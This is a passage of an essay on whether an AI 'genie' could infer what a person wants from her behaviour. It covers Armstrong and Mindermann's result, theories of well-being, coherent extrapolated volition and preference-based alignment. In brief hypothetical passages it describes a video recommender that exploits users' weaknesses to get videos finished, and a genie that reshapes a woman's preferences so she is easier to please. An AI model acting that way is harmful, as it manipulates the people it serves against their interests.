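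Later work on such "digital twins", language models loaded with data about one person, has been less encouraging. Peng and colleagues, in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), ran 19 studies comparing members of an American panel with their twins on 164 outcomes. The average correlation between person and twin was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. Detailed personal data helped capture differences between people but did little to improve predictions of a given person's exact answers. Human inconsistency can't explain a correlation that low. Even if people's answers on two occasions correlated at just 0.5, a perfect model of the stable part of those answers could reach a correlation of about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5) with a single answer.

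The models in these studies are now old, so the studies are a poor guide to what the best current models could do. They also don't test a genie's task. A survey question describes a situation in a sentence, while a genie has to predict a verdict on something that may never have happened to anyone.

In medicine, the corresponding proposal is a patient preference predictor, an algorithm that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. The idea is attractive because, as the stroke figures show, even a crude rule based on what most patients want can predict a patient's choice better than a relative can. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea, although some worried that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care or that the algorithm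 would be biased against minority groups. A common view among interviewees was that the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not have used a predictor, however accurate, because they had been trying to do what was best for the patient rather than predict what the patient would choose.

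## Why predicting every choice does not reveal what a person wants

Suppose a genie knows everything a particular woman would do and say in every possible situation. Morrison accepted that such a genie could be safe if it then did the right thing. To do that, it has to work out what she wants, but even perfect knowledge of her behaviour is compatible with her wanting anything at all.

The woman says she wants to lose weight, but she eats cake every evening. A friend would probably call her a weak-willed dieter, while a cynic might say she wants the cake and just enjoys talking about diets. The genie can predict what she says and what she eats under either view, so nothing she does will help it decide which view is right.

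### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem mathematically. A reward function *R* represents what a person wants by scoring every action in every situation. Her policy π is the full rule for what she does. A planner *p*, which includes her biases and lapses, turns the reward function into the policy, so *p*(*R*) = π. The genie knows π and has to find *p* and *R*. This is like trying to find two numbers when you know only that they add up to ten. The first number could be anything, as long as the second makes up the difference.

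Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner *p* gives *p*(*R*) = π. The proof is trivial, as they say themselves. It uses a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always produces π. Whether the wish is to be thin or to be eaten by wolves, this planner produces the same woman, who eats cake every evening and talks about losing weight. A person who worked this way would be very strange, but the judgement that people don't work this way doesn't come from the record of what she does.

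They also describe three degenerate readings, which fit any behaviour because they are built directly from it. The table lists them alongside the friend's reading.

| Reading | What she wants | How she acts on it | What a genie serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing, since every outcome scores 0 | She follows a fixed routine regardless | Anything at all |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what she does (score 1 for that, 0 for anything else) | She always takes the highest-scoring action | Keep the cake coming |
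| Perfectly anti-rational | To do anything except what she does (score −1 for that, 0 for anything else) | She always takes the lowest-scoring action | Stop her eating cake, and also stop her looking before she crosses the road |
| Weak-willed dieter | To lose weight, and also to enjoy cake | She gives too much weight to the pleasure in front of her | Help her eat less cake |

All four readings predict the same behaviour. Her saying that she wants to lose weight doesn't show which reading is right, because that is also behaviour each reading has to explain. On the perfectly rational reading, for example, she says it because saying it is one of the things she wants to do.

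Experiments wouldn't help either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares how economists and computer scientists infer what people value from their choices, suggests observing how people's behaviour changes in different environments. That can be very useful when the observer already knows how people turn wants into actions. But the genie already knows how she would behave in every environment, so it would learn nothing new from these experiments.

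### Why the simplest reading does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The genie could likewise choose the simplest interpretation of the person's choices, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description.

Unfortunately, the degenerate readings are always close to the shortest possible. Each reading pairs a planner with a reward function that together generate the woman's behaviour, so no reading can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. A degenerate reading adds only a line or two to that description, such as "score 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, then take the highest score".

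Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the ordinary reading is longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias, called anchoring, would have to specify how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for each good, and why the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

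This part of the argument isn't a proof, because the woman's behaviour comes from her brain, and the shortest program for that behaviour might have wants in one part and a flawed planner in another. The ordinary reading would then be the shortest, and the degenerate ones would be slightly longer because they have to contain the behaviour. Nobody has ruled this out, though it would be lucky if evolution had divided the brain so neatly.

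Even then, wants with their signs reversed can fit the same choices. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evening without cake is worth 5 to her in eventual slimness, and an evening with cake is worth 3 in pleasure. She counts delayed benefits at half their value, so she compares 2.5 with 3 and eats the cake. Now suppose instead that slimness is worth −5 and cake −3, and that she still halves delayed effects but picks the *lower* score. She compares −2.5 with −3 and eats the cake. Reversing the signs of both the wants and the planner always leaves behaviour unchanged, and it adds almost nothing to the description. But a genie serving the reversed wants would try to keep her heavy, and would prefer to do so with food she enjoyed less than cake.

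Even a small difference in description length could matter. If each extra bit halves a theory's probability, a ten-bit difference makes the shorter theory about a thousand times more likely. But which theory is shorter may depend on whether the programming language records benefits to maximise or costs to minimise, which has nothing to do with the woman.

The choice of language also matters more generally. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the ordinary reading is the single character 0 and every other reading takes pages. The simplest reading would then be the right one, but only because the designer had made it so. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing signs or building a degenerate reading from a policy, need only short programs. What makes a language reasonable in general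 is an open question, which is a real limitation of the result. This doesn't help the genie much, though, because anyone designing a language to favour the right reading would first have to know which reading was right.

They also consider other measures of simplicity. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't rule out the indifferent reading, in which the woman wants nothing, because that program runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring only the wants to be simple favours this same reading, while requiring only the planner to be simple favours the readings in which she is perfectly rational or perfectly anti-rational.

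### How badly the genie could do

The genie's *regret* is the difference between how well it could have served the person's real wants and how well it does. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the genie does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function.

Suppose we score every plan by a person's wants, from 0 for the worst possible plan to 100 for the best. If the genie's plan scores 70, its regret, the gap between its score and the best score, is 30. But if she wants the exact opposite, the worst plan becomes the best, and the genie's regret is 70. The two regrets add up to 100 for any plan, so at least one of them is always 50 or more. Since her behaviour fits both sets of wants, the genie can't tell from it which regret is the real one.

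This worst-case bound gives the possibility that she wants to be ruined the same standing as the possibility that she wants to be well. No sane person would do that, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sane person is relying on something other than the record of her behavior.

### What has to be added

They call the missing ingredient a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as an error or a real want, which observation alone can't supply. If we assume that what a person says when calm counts for more than what she does with a cake in front of her, the dieter is weak-willed, but if we assume that her actions count for more, she is a cake lover. Sensible people use both assumptions, and the same person sometimes does so in one day.

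Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of the assumptions people use to infer what someone wants. Some are so obvious that people rarely state them, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Others are more open to dispute, such as the rule that a person's moral values should override their tastes. Gorman and Armstrong doubt that anyone could write out all of these assumptions by hand.

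Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what *is* cannot by themselves establish what *ought* to be. Calling the cake a lapse implies that the person who ate it ought, by her own standards, to have left it alone. A list of what she did, however long, contains no such standard. Her wants therefore differ from a fact like her height, which the genie could learn by gathering more evidence.

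Missing a lapse can harm users even when the "genie" is only a website. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a thousand. In their model, people are more likely to finish a video if it suits their preferences or if its tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on them. A system that knew users' preferences and weaknesses, and tried only to get videos finished, succeeded about 77% of the time. One that always chose the video the user would like best succeeded about 46% of the time. When they scored the viewing by its value to the user, with 0 for doing something else instead, the first system averaged about −2.4 and the second about +3. A system that took every finished video as a sign of what people wanted would count the first result as a success. The figures come from a simulation that counts only preferences as valuable, so they illustrate the danger but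 don't measure it.

### What recent work proves by assuming more

Theorems that recover wants from behaviour rely on assumptions of this kind, usually that people are rational or nearly so. Even then, some ambiguity remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 result that, even if an observer knows how the world responds to a person's actions, her behaviour determines her rewards only up to a term that depends on her situation. For example, a hidden bonus that she received on entering a situation and gave back on leaving would never affect her choices. The observer may also not know her beliefs or her patience. The dieter might think that cake is harmless, or care little about next year. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that an observer can sometimes identify beliefs by treating the wants as known, for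 example by assuming that a player serving in a game wants to win.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the person gets better over time at getting what she wants, rather than being good at it from the start. An observer sees her actions but not how rewarding she finds them. In one version, her average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as she does by guessing that she likes her last choice best. In the simplest setting, the observer's total loss is at most one unit more than the limit on hers. But no method is guaranteed to find out *how much* she prefers one option to another, because for every method there is some learner for whom the error keeps growing in proportion to time.

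If someone has eaten cake every evening for years, this method implies that she likes cake best. The theorem is sound, but its assumption doesn't hold for a person with a lasting weakness.

In their other version, she chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β*R*), where *R* is her current estimate of how rewarding it is and β measures how reliably she follows her wants. If her estimates become accurate fast enough, an observer who knows β can recover the strength of her preferences by counting her choices. Suppose she settles into eating cake on nine evenings out of ten. Then e^(β*d*) = 9, where *d* is how much more she values cake than going without, so *d* is about 2.2/β. If β is 1, *d* is 2.2, and if β is 10, *d* is 0.22. If β were −1, she would prefer going without cake by 2.2. The model doesn't allow negative values of β, so it excludes the anti-rational reading by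 definition.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to infer what someone wants from their behaviour, using examples labelled with the true rewards. They prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, the model infers rewards as well as the evidence allows, even from clumsy behaviour, provided that new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. The method also works well in robotics tasks, where experimenters know the true rewards because they set the tasks. To use it on the dieter, somebody would have to collect examples of behaviour from many people like her whose real wants were already known.

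Behaviour can at least rule out some combinations of assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver with limited attention and tests whether its behaviour can be explained by assuming full attention, an unknown extra reward, and some randomness and impatience. Those assumptions failed to capture what the driver did. The assumption of perfect rationality fits every behaviour only because it allows a person to want anything, however odd. If there are limits on what people can want, some behaviour makes sense only as a mistake. An observer who knew those limits would be much closer to interpreting the dieter correctly, but would again have to learn them from something other than her behaviour.

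### People manage it, so perhaps a machine can

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so the agreement has limits. But a genie with the shared assumptions could presumably judge what the dieter wants about as well as her friends do.

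Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes two ways a machine's attempt to learn preferences might go. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples as biases or preferences, and those labels allow the machine to learn from everything people have written about wants, from novels to psychology papers. Without the labels, it could treat all that writing as mere behaviour, not as information about what people want. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and the machine goes wrong whenever it moves beyond the labelled cases. He regards anchoring as formally very close to a taste. Paying more for a wine after seeing a high number is a bias, while paying more for it by candlelight is a preference, but the difference is hard to write down.

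Chatbots that talk fluently about willpower have made the optimistic scenario more plausible, at least for familiar cases. A model trained on human text can predict what most people would say about the dieter, but that is still only a prediction of behaviour. Somebody has to tell the genie to treat those judgments as the truth about what she wants. That instruction is short, and the theorem doesn't require the necessary assumptions to be long or hard to state. It helps least where people disagree, or where a powerful genie creates situations that nobody has ever judged.

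Looking inside the brain might also narrow down what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. Perhaps she wants money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, has judged from his manner that his hand is better, and hopes to flatter him by losing. Her call fits both explanations, but her brain would have reached the decision differently in each case. If it was estimating the odds from the cards, she wanted the money.

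This works only if the observer knows what each part of the process does. A companion essay to *Learning human preferences* distinguishes between knowing an agent's behaviour, the mechanism behind it, and which parts of the mechanism to label "beliefs" or "preferences". Simplicity is a good guide for inferring the mechanism from behaviour, but a poor one for labelling its parts. For example, labelling almost the whole brain "preferences" is simpler than finding the boundaries of several parts. Additional rules help, such as assuming that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, but somebody has to supply them. One reader wondered what would happen if no part of the mechanism corresponded to preferences.

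A scan of the dieter might find one process that draws her towards the cake and another that resists it. Her friend and the cynic would see the same scan but disagree about which process is her real want. Her friend would say it is the resistance, and would call the pull towards the cake a temptation. The cynic would say she really wants the cake and resists it because she has read too many magazines.

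### Wants that do not exist until someone asks

All of this assumes that the woman has a definite want for the genie to find. In a 2015 comment on Yudkowsky's post, Richard Kennaway suggested that there may be no answer until someone asks the question. If so, the genie couldn't discover what she wants by gathering more evidence, because the want wouldn't exist yet.

Psychologists describe people as *constructing* preferences while being questioned, and several findings that Armstrong and Mindermann cite fit this description. In the anchoring experiment, the amount people would pay for goods depended partly on an unrelated number. Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig reported in 1983 that the order of questions could change people's answers about their own values. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied choices between gambles where people disagree about which choice is rational. When the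 researchers argued for one of the choices, some participants changed their earlier answers.

These findings are consistent with participants having had fixed preferences beforehand that the questions measured badly. In that case, it should be possible to correct for the wording and get a stable answer. But if people construct their preferences when asked, different fair ways of asking could lead to different answers, each of which the person would sincerely defend. The Slovic and Tversky result slightly supports construction, because participants changed their answers after hearing an argument, which is a good reason to change one's mind. Each explanation is probably true of some questions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats the constructed nature of preferences as a reason to doubt that a reward function can represent what people value.

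Perfect prediction does not solve the genie's problem. Suppose the dieter would ask for help with her weight if the genie first mentioned her health, and for a better cake if it first mentioned her birthday. The genie knows this, so by choosing what to mention first, it in practice chooses her wish.

A commenter called Jiro replied to Kennaway that the cases hardest to settle are usually those where a mistake matters least. This is a good answer to many cases. If changing the order of two questions changes someone's answer, the options may well be almost equally good for them, as with the earlier choice between 200 and 201 years of life.

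Suppose a teacher has cancer of the larynx. An operation would give her about ten more years but take away her voice, while radiotherapy would save her voice and give her about seven. She can't decide. If the options were nearly equal to her, adding a month of life to either one should settle the matter, but she may well find that neither addition does. She has no common scale for years of life and the ability to speak, so she can be undecided even though an enormous amount is at stake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers who collect data on preferences often make people choose between options they can't compare. The data then include preferences that those people didn't have.

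If the teacher has no settled want, the genie doesn't go against one by choosing the operation. She could still wake up unable to speak and consider the genie's choice a disaster. Someone in her position could equally consider it a disaster to have lost three years of life to keep her voice. So Jiro is right to say "usually", but a genie powerful enough to grant large wishes will meet the exceptions.

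Part of his reply still holds here. The same 2025 work describes research on choices made in two stages, in which people first discard every option that is clearly worse than another, then choose among the rest by some further criterion, often partly by chance. The teacher can't rank the two treatments, but she would immediately reject dying untreated within the year. A genie could predict that and avoid the outcomes she would reject, even if it didn't know which treatment to choose. The choice between treatments may be worth leaving open for a while. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, an agent who is unsure of its own values can expect to gain by refining them before it acts. A genie that operated on the teacher overnight would take that chance away from her.

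## What a person's best interests are and who can define them

The teacher with cancer of the larynx had no settled preference between the two treatments for a genie to find, but one of them might still have been better for her. Morrison claims in his fourth step that only you can define your best interests. Whether he is right depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it.

### Three theories of well-being

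Philosophers call what is ultimately good for a person their *well-being*, and they usually sort theories of it into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. (Derek Parfit set out this scheme in 1984, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a more expansive one.)

For a hedonist, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The usual test is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you would most enjoy, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of your life. You would have no idea that none of it was real. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be good for you. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake, and many people agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* suggests hedonists could reply that people who value real achievement for its own sake may get more pleasure from life than people who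 chase pleasure. The habit of valuing achievement could therefore be worth having even if hedonism is true.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled. If you want to write a novel, a machine that only makes you feel as though you have written one doesn't fulfill your desire. The simplest version of the theory has difficulty with the case of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. As a young man, he can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either job, so he stays. He gets what he wants, but he might have been much happier as a gardener.

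Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. They can point to John Rawls's grass-counter, a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A desire theorist seems forced to say that counting grass is the best life for her, while an objective-list theorist can call it a waste. Critics find such lists elitist, and some theorists compromise by counting friendship or knowledge as a benefit only to someone who enjoys or wants it.

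| Theory | What a genie would have to know | Could an outsider know it in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How pleasant or painful each possible life would feel | Probably, if brains and behaviour reveal feelings. The person also has to guess about lives she hasn't led. |
| Desire theory | What she wants, or would want if she knew more | Only with added assumptions about which of her actions are mistakes |
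| Objective list | What belongs on the list, and which options would give her those things | Yes, as far as anyone can. She has no special knowledge of what belongs on the list. |

Step 4 of Morrison's argument depends on a theory in which a person's own attitudes settle what is good for them. Hedonism and objective list theories don't meet this requirement. If the monk's good is pleasure, a gardener who has known him for years may judge better than he can how much he would enjoy the garden. If his good is a list of things such as friendship and knowledge, he has no more say than anyone else about what belongs on it.

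Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that, on a desire-based theory, a person's desires *ground* her good instead of merely tracking it. Something is good for her because she has the right sort of desire for it. The theory's appeal comes from the intuition, described in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, that the standards for judging a person's life shouldn't be completely alien to her own ends.

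Even this doesn't fully establish Morrison's conclusion. If a man's liking for peaches makes peaches good for him, his wife can still know that he likes them. To conclude that only he can *describe* his good, Morrison would need his first premise, that nobody else can know your mind, most of which he gave up when he accepted Roko's genie. His claim is stronger if "define" means *decide*, because on a desire theory the man's attitudes determine what is good for him, no matter who knows about them.

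A libertarian may not need step 4, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone could hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people and still think it wrong to interfere with how they live.

### What you would want if you knew more

The theory that whatever you now want is good for you implies that some harmful things are good for you. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives the example of being thirsty and wanting to drink from a glass that holds poison. Sobel's example is a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart who doesn't know that they are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. The theory can also miss real benefits, since someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it even if they would love it.

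The usual fix is a full-information account, on which a person's good is what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed. Henry Sidgwick (1874) considered the view that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of each action open to him. In Rawls's (1971) version, the person chooses a plan of life after careful reflection on the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry the plan out. Richard Brandt (1979) counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.

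*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes how the requirements accumulate. A person has to know the facts about both an option and its alternatives, and be able to understand them. She may also need to have experienced each life, since even a full description of a film won't show her how it would affect her. Finally, she has to reason properly from all this to what she should do.

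Becoming fully informed may change a person so much that her new wants no longer suit her original self. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. That self would want a hard problem to work on, which has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. In a 2012 post on LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give a more everyday example. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up the session times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look.

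Peter Railton's 1986 solution was to have the informed self advise the actual one. A person's good is what he would want his actual self to want, if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. The informed filmgoer can therefore advise her actual self to look up the times, even though she already knows them, and the mathematician doesn't have to want the labourer to study theorems.

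Railton's version is a great improvement, but it takes the decision away from the labourer, whom Morrison wanted to leave in charge. An imaginary adviser, rather than the labourer's own wants or choices, determines what is good for him, and anyone may try to work out what that adviser would recommend.

### Too many lives for one mind

Perhaps nobody could be such an adviser. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable because a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. Even someone choosing among only five careers, three cities and four partners has sixty combinations, and at fifty years each she would need three thousand years to try them all. Loeb raised similar practical worries and also asked which facts the informed person is supposed to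 have. If they are the facts known to the science of her own day, then what is good for her changes whenever scientists make a discovery.

The imaginary adviser can have as much time as the theory requires, so time is a lesser difficulty than whether one adviser could appreciate every life a person might lead. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in every point of view we would have in our different lives, and argues that it is incoherent. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) illustrates the problem with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Appreciating the sympathetic life takes sensibilities that the obtuse life would stifle, and a person who has them can't be fully at home in the obtuse life. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is different,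 because eating licorice doesn't change a person's tastes. An adviser able to appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it would have no independent personality with which to prefer either.

To avoid this problem, Sobel considered an adviser who lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like living it, so the adviser might still misjudge it. Remembering so many lives at once might also drive the adviser mad. A theorist could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, but perhaps nobody enough like the original person would.

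A woman's outlook also changes as she ages, so the informed versions of her at twenty, forty and seventy may disagree, and picking one of them seems arbitrary. And an adviser who has known every perfection might conclude that the actual person, so limited by comparison, would be better off dead. Sobel argues that this contrast could bias the adviser, much as people might misjudge their own lives after an accident that damaged their minds.

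These are real difficulties for a theory that has to rank every possible life, but they matter less when one option is much better than the other. People can rank being in a burning building below an evening at home without ever having been in one, and a genie that only had to avoid disasters would mostly face comparisons like that. The teacher's choice between her voice and three years of life is closer to the cases Sobel and Rosati have in mind.

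### Why listen to the adviser?

Even if a perfect adviser is possible, Rosati doubts that the actual person would have any reason to listen. She argues that what is good for someone must connect with what they care about. For example, a woman might freely point out her friends' failings. Her adviser has to feel for her friends to understand how much this hurts them, and so may want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would like her to.

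Shemmer adds that the adviser has to be on the person's side. John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this doesn't show that cleaning is good for the neighbour. If an informed self wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would naturally conclude that he wants his actual self to suffer. So the adviser must be benevolent. But benevolence means aiming at someone's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Shemmer tries requiring instead that the advice be reasonable and that somebody the person has reason to trust could see the justification for it. He concludes that what passes this test doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

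Defenders can reply in several ways. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that a perfect adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to accounts that demand *all* the information. A person's good could instead be what she would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. In the 1997 thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. On this approach, a tactless woman who would like to be kinder already has some reason to listen to a kinder adviser.

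Murphy (1999) recommended dropping the idealisation and going back to what people actually desire. The poisoned glass is less of a problem for this simple theory than it seems. The thirsty man wants water, and he wants the liquid in the glass only because he believes it is water, so drinking it doesn't give him what he is after. This defence is less convincing for the monk, because he has never formed the desire that the garden would satisfy, so he isn't choosing the wrong means to something he wants.

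In 2005 David Enoch challenged theorists who define a person's good by her idealised desires to explain why they idealise at all. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it noon, there would be no reason to prefer a charged battery to a flat one. Giving a person better information likewise makes sense if her desires detect a good that exists independently of them. But on the view that *On the limits of idealized values* calls idealizing subjectivism, her idealised attitudes are what make things valuable, so this reason for idealising is not available.

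Sobel answered Enoch on the subjectivists' behalf, although fifteen years earlier he had called their favourite theory unworkable. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, she cleans her palate between flavours so that she responds to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used an hour ago. The tester can ask for this without assuming that one flavour is the right favourite whatever she thinks of it. In the same way, information helps someone choosing between lives respond to what those lives are actually like.

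This is a good reason to consult an informed self, but it doesn't show that a fully informed self could exist. If Sobel was right in 1994, nobody can fully define your best interests, including you. Morrison makes an exception for the person herself, so he needs to defend it separately. The obvious defence is that everyone is ignorant, but each person is the least ignorant about their own life. That is plausible for most everyday matters, but it is a claim about who guesses best, and a genie might guess better. A human being has to hold both the sympathetic life and the obtuse one in a single mind, whereas a genie could model the two women separately and compare what each thinks of her life. It would still need some way to weigh their verdicts against each other.

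### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that ordinary people face a version of this problem. A woman who has never had a child can't rationally decide whether to have one by picturing both futures and picking the one she likes better. She can't know what having a child will be like for her, so she can't put a value on it. Having a child will also change what she cares about, so as a mother she may judge her life by different values. Paul suggests that she could ask herself whether she wants to discover what that life is like.

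She could sensibly find out how other parents have fared, but an outsider can use the same evidence, and a midwife who has known a thousand new mothers has more of it than she does.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes choices that determine what the chooser will later prefer. A philosopher can take a post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler, and he will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Someone else is wondering whether to marry. If she does, she will adopt exacting ideals of marriage and wish she were single. If she doesn't, her standards will be lower and she will wish she were married.

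If people's actual preferences determine what is best for them, as Morrison's appeal to individually chosen actions suggests, then any choice the philosopher makes is right, and the unmarried woman will choose wrongly whatever she does. Neither can use the theory to decide, because which life is best depends on which one they are going to lead, and someone who already knows that has nothing left to deliberate about.

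More information wouldn't always help. If the woman wants to be married only on condition that she will still like it, learning that she won't should change her mind. But if she thinks marriage is sacred, she wants it whether or not she will enjoy it, and facts about her later feelings needn't change her mind.

Bykvist also shows that two seemingly obvious principles can contradict each other. The table applies his numbers to an invented story about a woman who can stay in her village or emigrate. A positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she is against it, and 0 means she is indifferent.

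| | Her attitude to life in the village | Her attitude to life abroad |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays | 0 | −2 |
| If she emigrates | 8 | 6 |

Whether she stays or emigrates, she will prefer village life to life abroad, so village life must surely be better for her. But she will be indifferent to her life if she stays and glad of it if she emigrates. So life abroad is good for her and village life isn't, which means village life can't be better.

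Bykvist gives up the principle that a life is better for her if she would prefer it whichever life she led. He compares how she would feel about each life while actually leading it, here 0 for the village and 6 for life abroad, and ignores how she would have felt about a life she never led. This assumes that the two lives are equally worthwhile in other respects, and that it makes sense to compare the feelings of two possible versions of the same woman. He finds such comparisons commonplace, since people readily say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

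If Bykvist is right, the woman has no special authority over the answer. She will only ever experience one row of the table, and a genie that could predict both rows would know more about her best interests than she does. Bykvist's rule could also give a powerful genie a reason to cheat by turning her into someone who is delighted with whatever life is easiest to provide. He assumes that only rational, autonomous and authentic attitudes count, which should rule out rewiring her brain, but it may not rule out moving her somewhere that would slowly make her easier to please.

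### An idealised standard for a genie

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition resembles a full-information account but has a different purpose. In 2004 he proposed that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and that it act on those wishes where they agree. A comment beneath the 2012 LessWrong post explains roughly how this could work. The AI builds an accurate model of how a woman makes decisions, and the model predicts that she will drink from a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. The AI then replaces the beliefs in the model with its own, more accurate ones and runs it again, and the model now predicts that she would choose water. The difficult part is separating her beliefs from her values, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

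Railton was explaining what a person's good is, so his theory needs a plausible answer for every case. CEV, applied to one person, is a method an AI could use to find out what is good for her, and crazy88 and the co-author think this protects it from some objections. Enoch's question about the watch has an easy answer because CEV is supposed to be an instrument, and it makes sense to improve one. A method can also be useful despite occasional errors that would refute a definition, and a genie doesn't need an exact ranking of sixty lives to avoid disasters.

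Sobel's objections still apply to any version in which a single extrapolated self has to judge everything. Her extrapolated wishes may depend on the age at which the AI starts, she may need the amnesia treatment to compare lives, and she may decide that the original would be better off dead. The post therefore suggests a parliament, an idea it takes from Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of the person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and some of them vote and trade with one another over what to do. No delegate has to remember all the lives, so the problems with amnesia disappear, and the voting combines the conflicting voices. The delegates might still think the original better off dead. If most of the possible lives would drive her mad, a random selection of delegates could be mostly mad too. (Detailed simulations might also be people, which is the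 mindcrime worry again.)

A vote may not settle the matter either. Bykvist, making a different point, describes someone with three possible lives, A, B and C. If she led A, she would rank them C, A, B; if she led B, A, B, C; and if she led C, B, C, A. In a parliament of those three selves, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a majority would vote to replace any life they chose. Trading could break the deadlock if one self cared much more than the others, but then the AI would have to compare how much each self cared.

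Yudkowsky's wording partly answers Rosati's objection about authority, because he wants the AI to extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated. The tactless woman wouldn't get a kinder adviser unless she wanted one. But the monk, who has no conception of gardening, might never wish to learn about it.

### Preferences standing in for values

AI developers mostly use something much simpler than CEV. Usually, a rater picks the better of two answers from a model, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. About 91% didn't refer to any particular group of people whose values the AI should follow, and 53%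 treated values as unchanging. They object that using preferences this way reduces complex values, which depend on how people live, to choices between two options.

The sample used by Smart and colleagues may make the problem look more widespread than it is. They started from four well-known papers, all closely tied to training models on human feedback, and then collected papers that cited them, so preferences were bound to be common in the sample. They also often disagreed when classifying papers. They report average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen questions in their table average about 70%. On whether a paper defined values, they agreed 75% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22.

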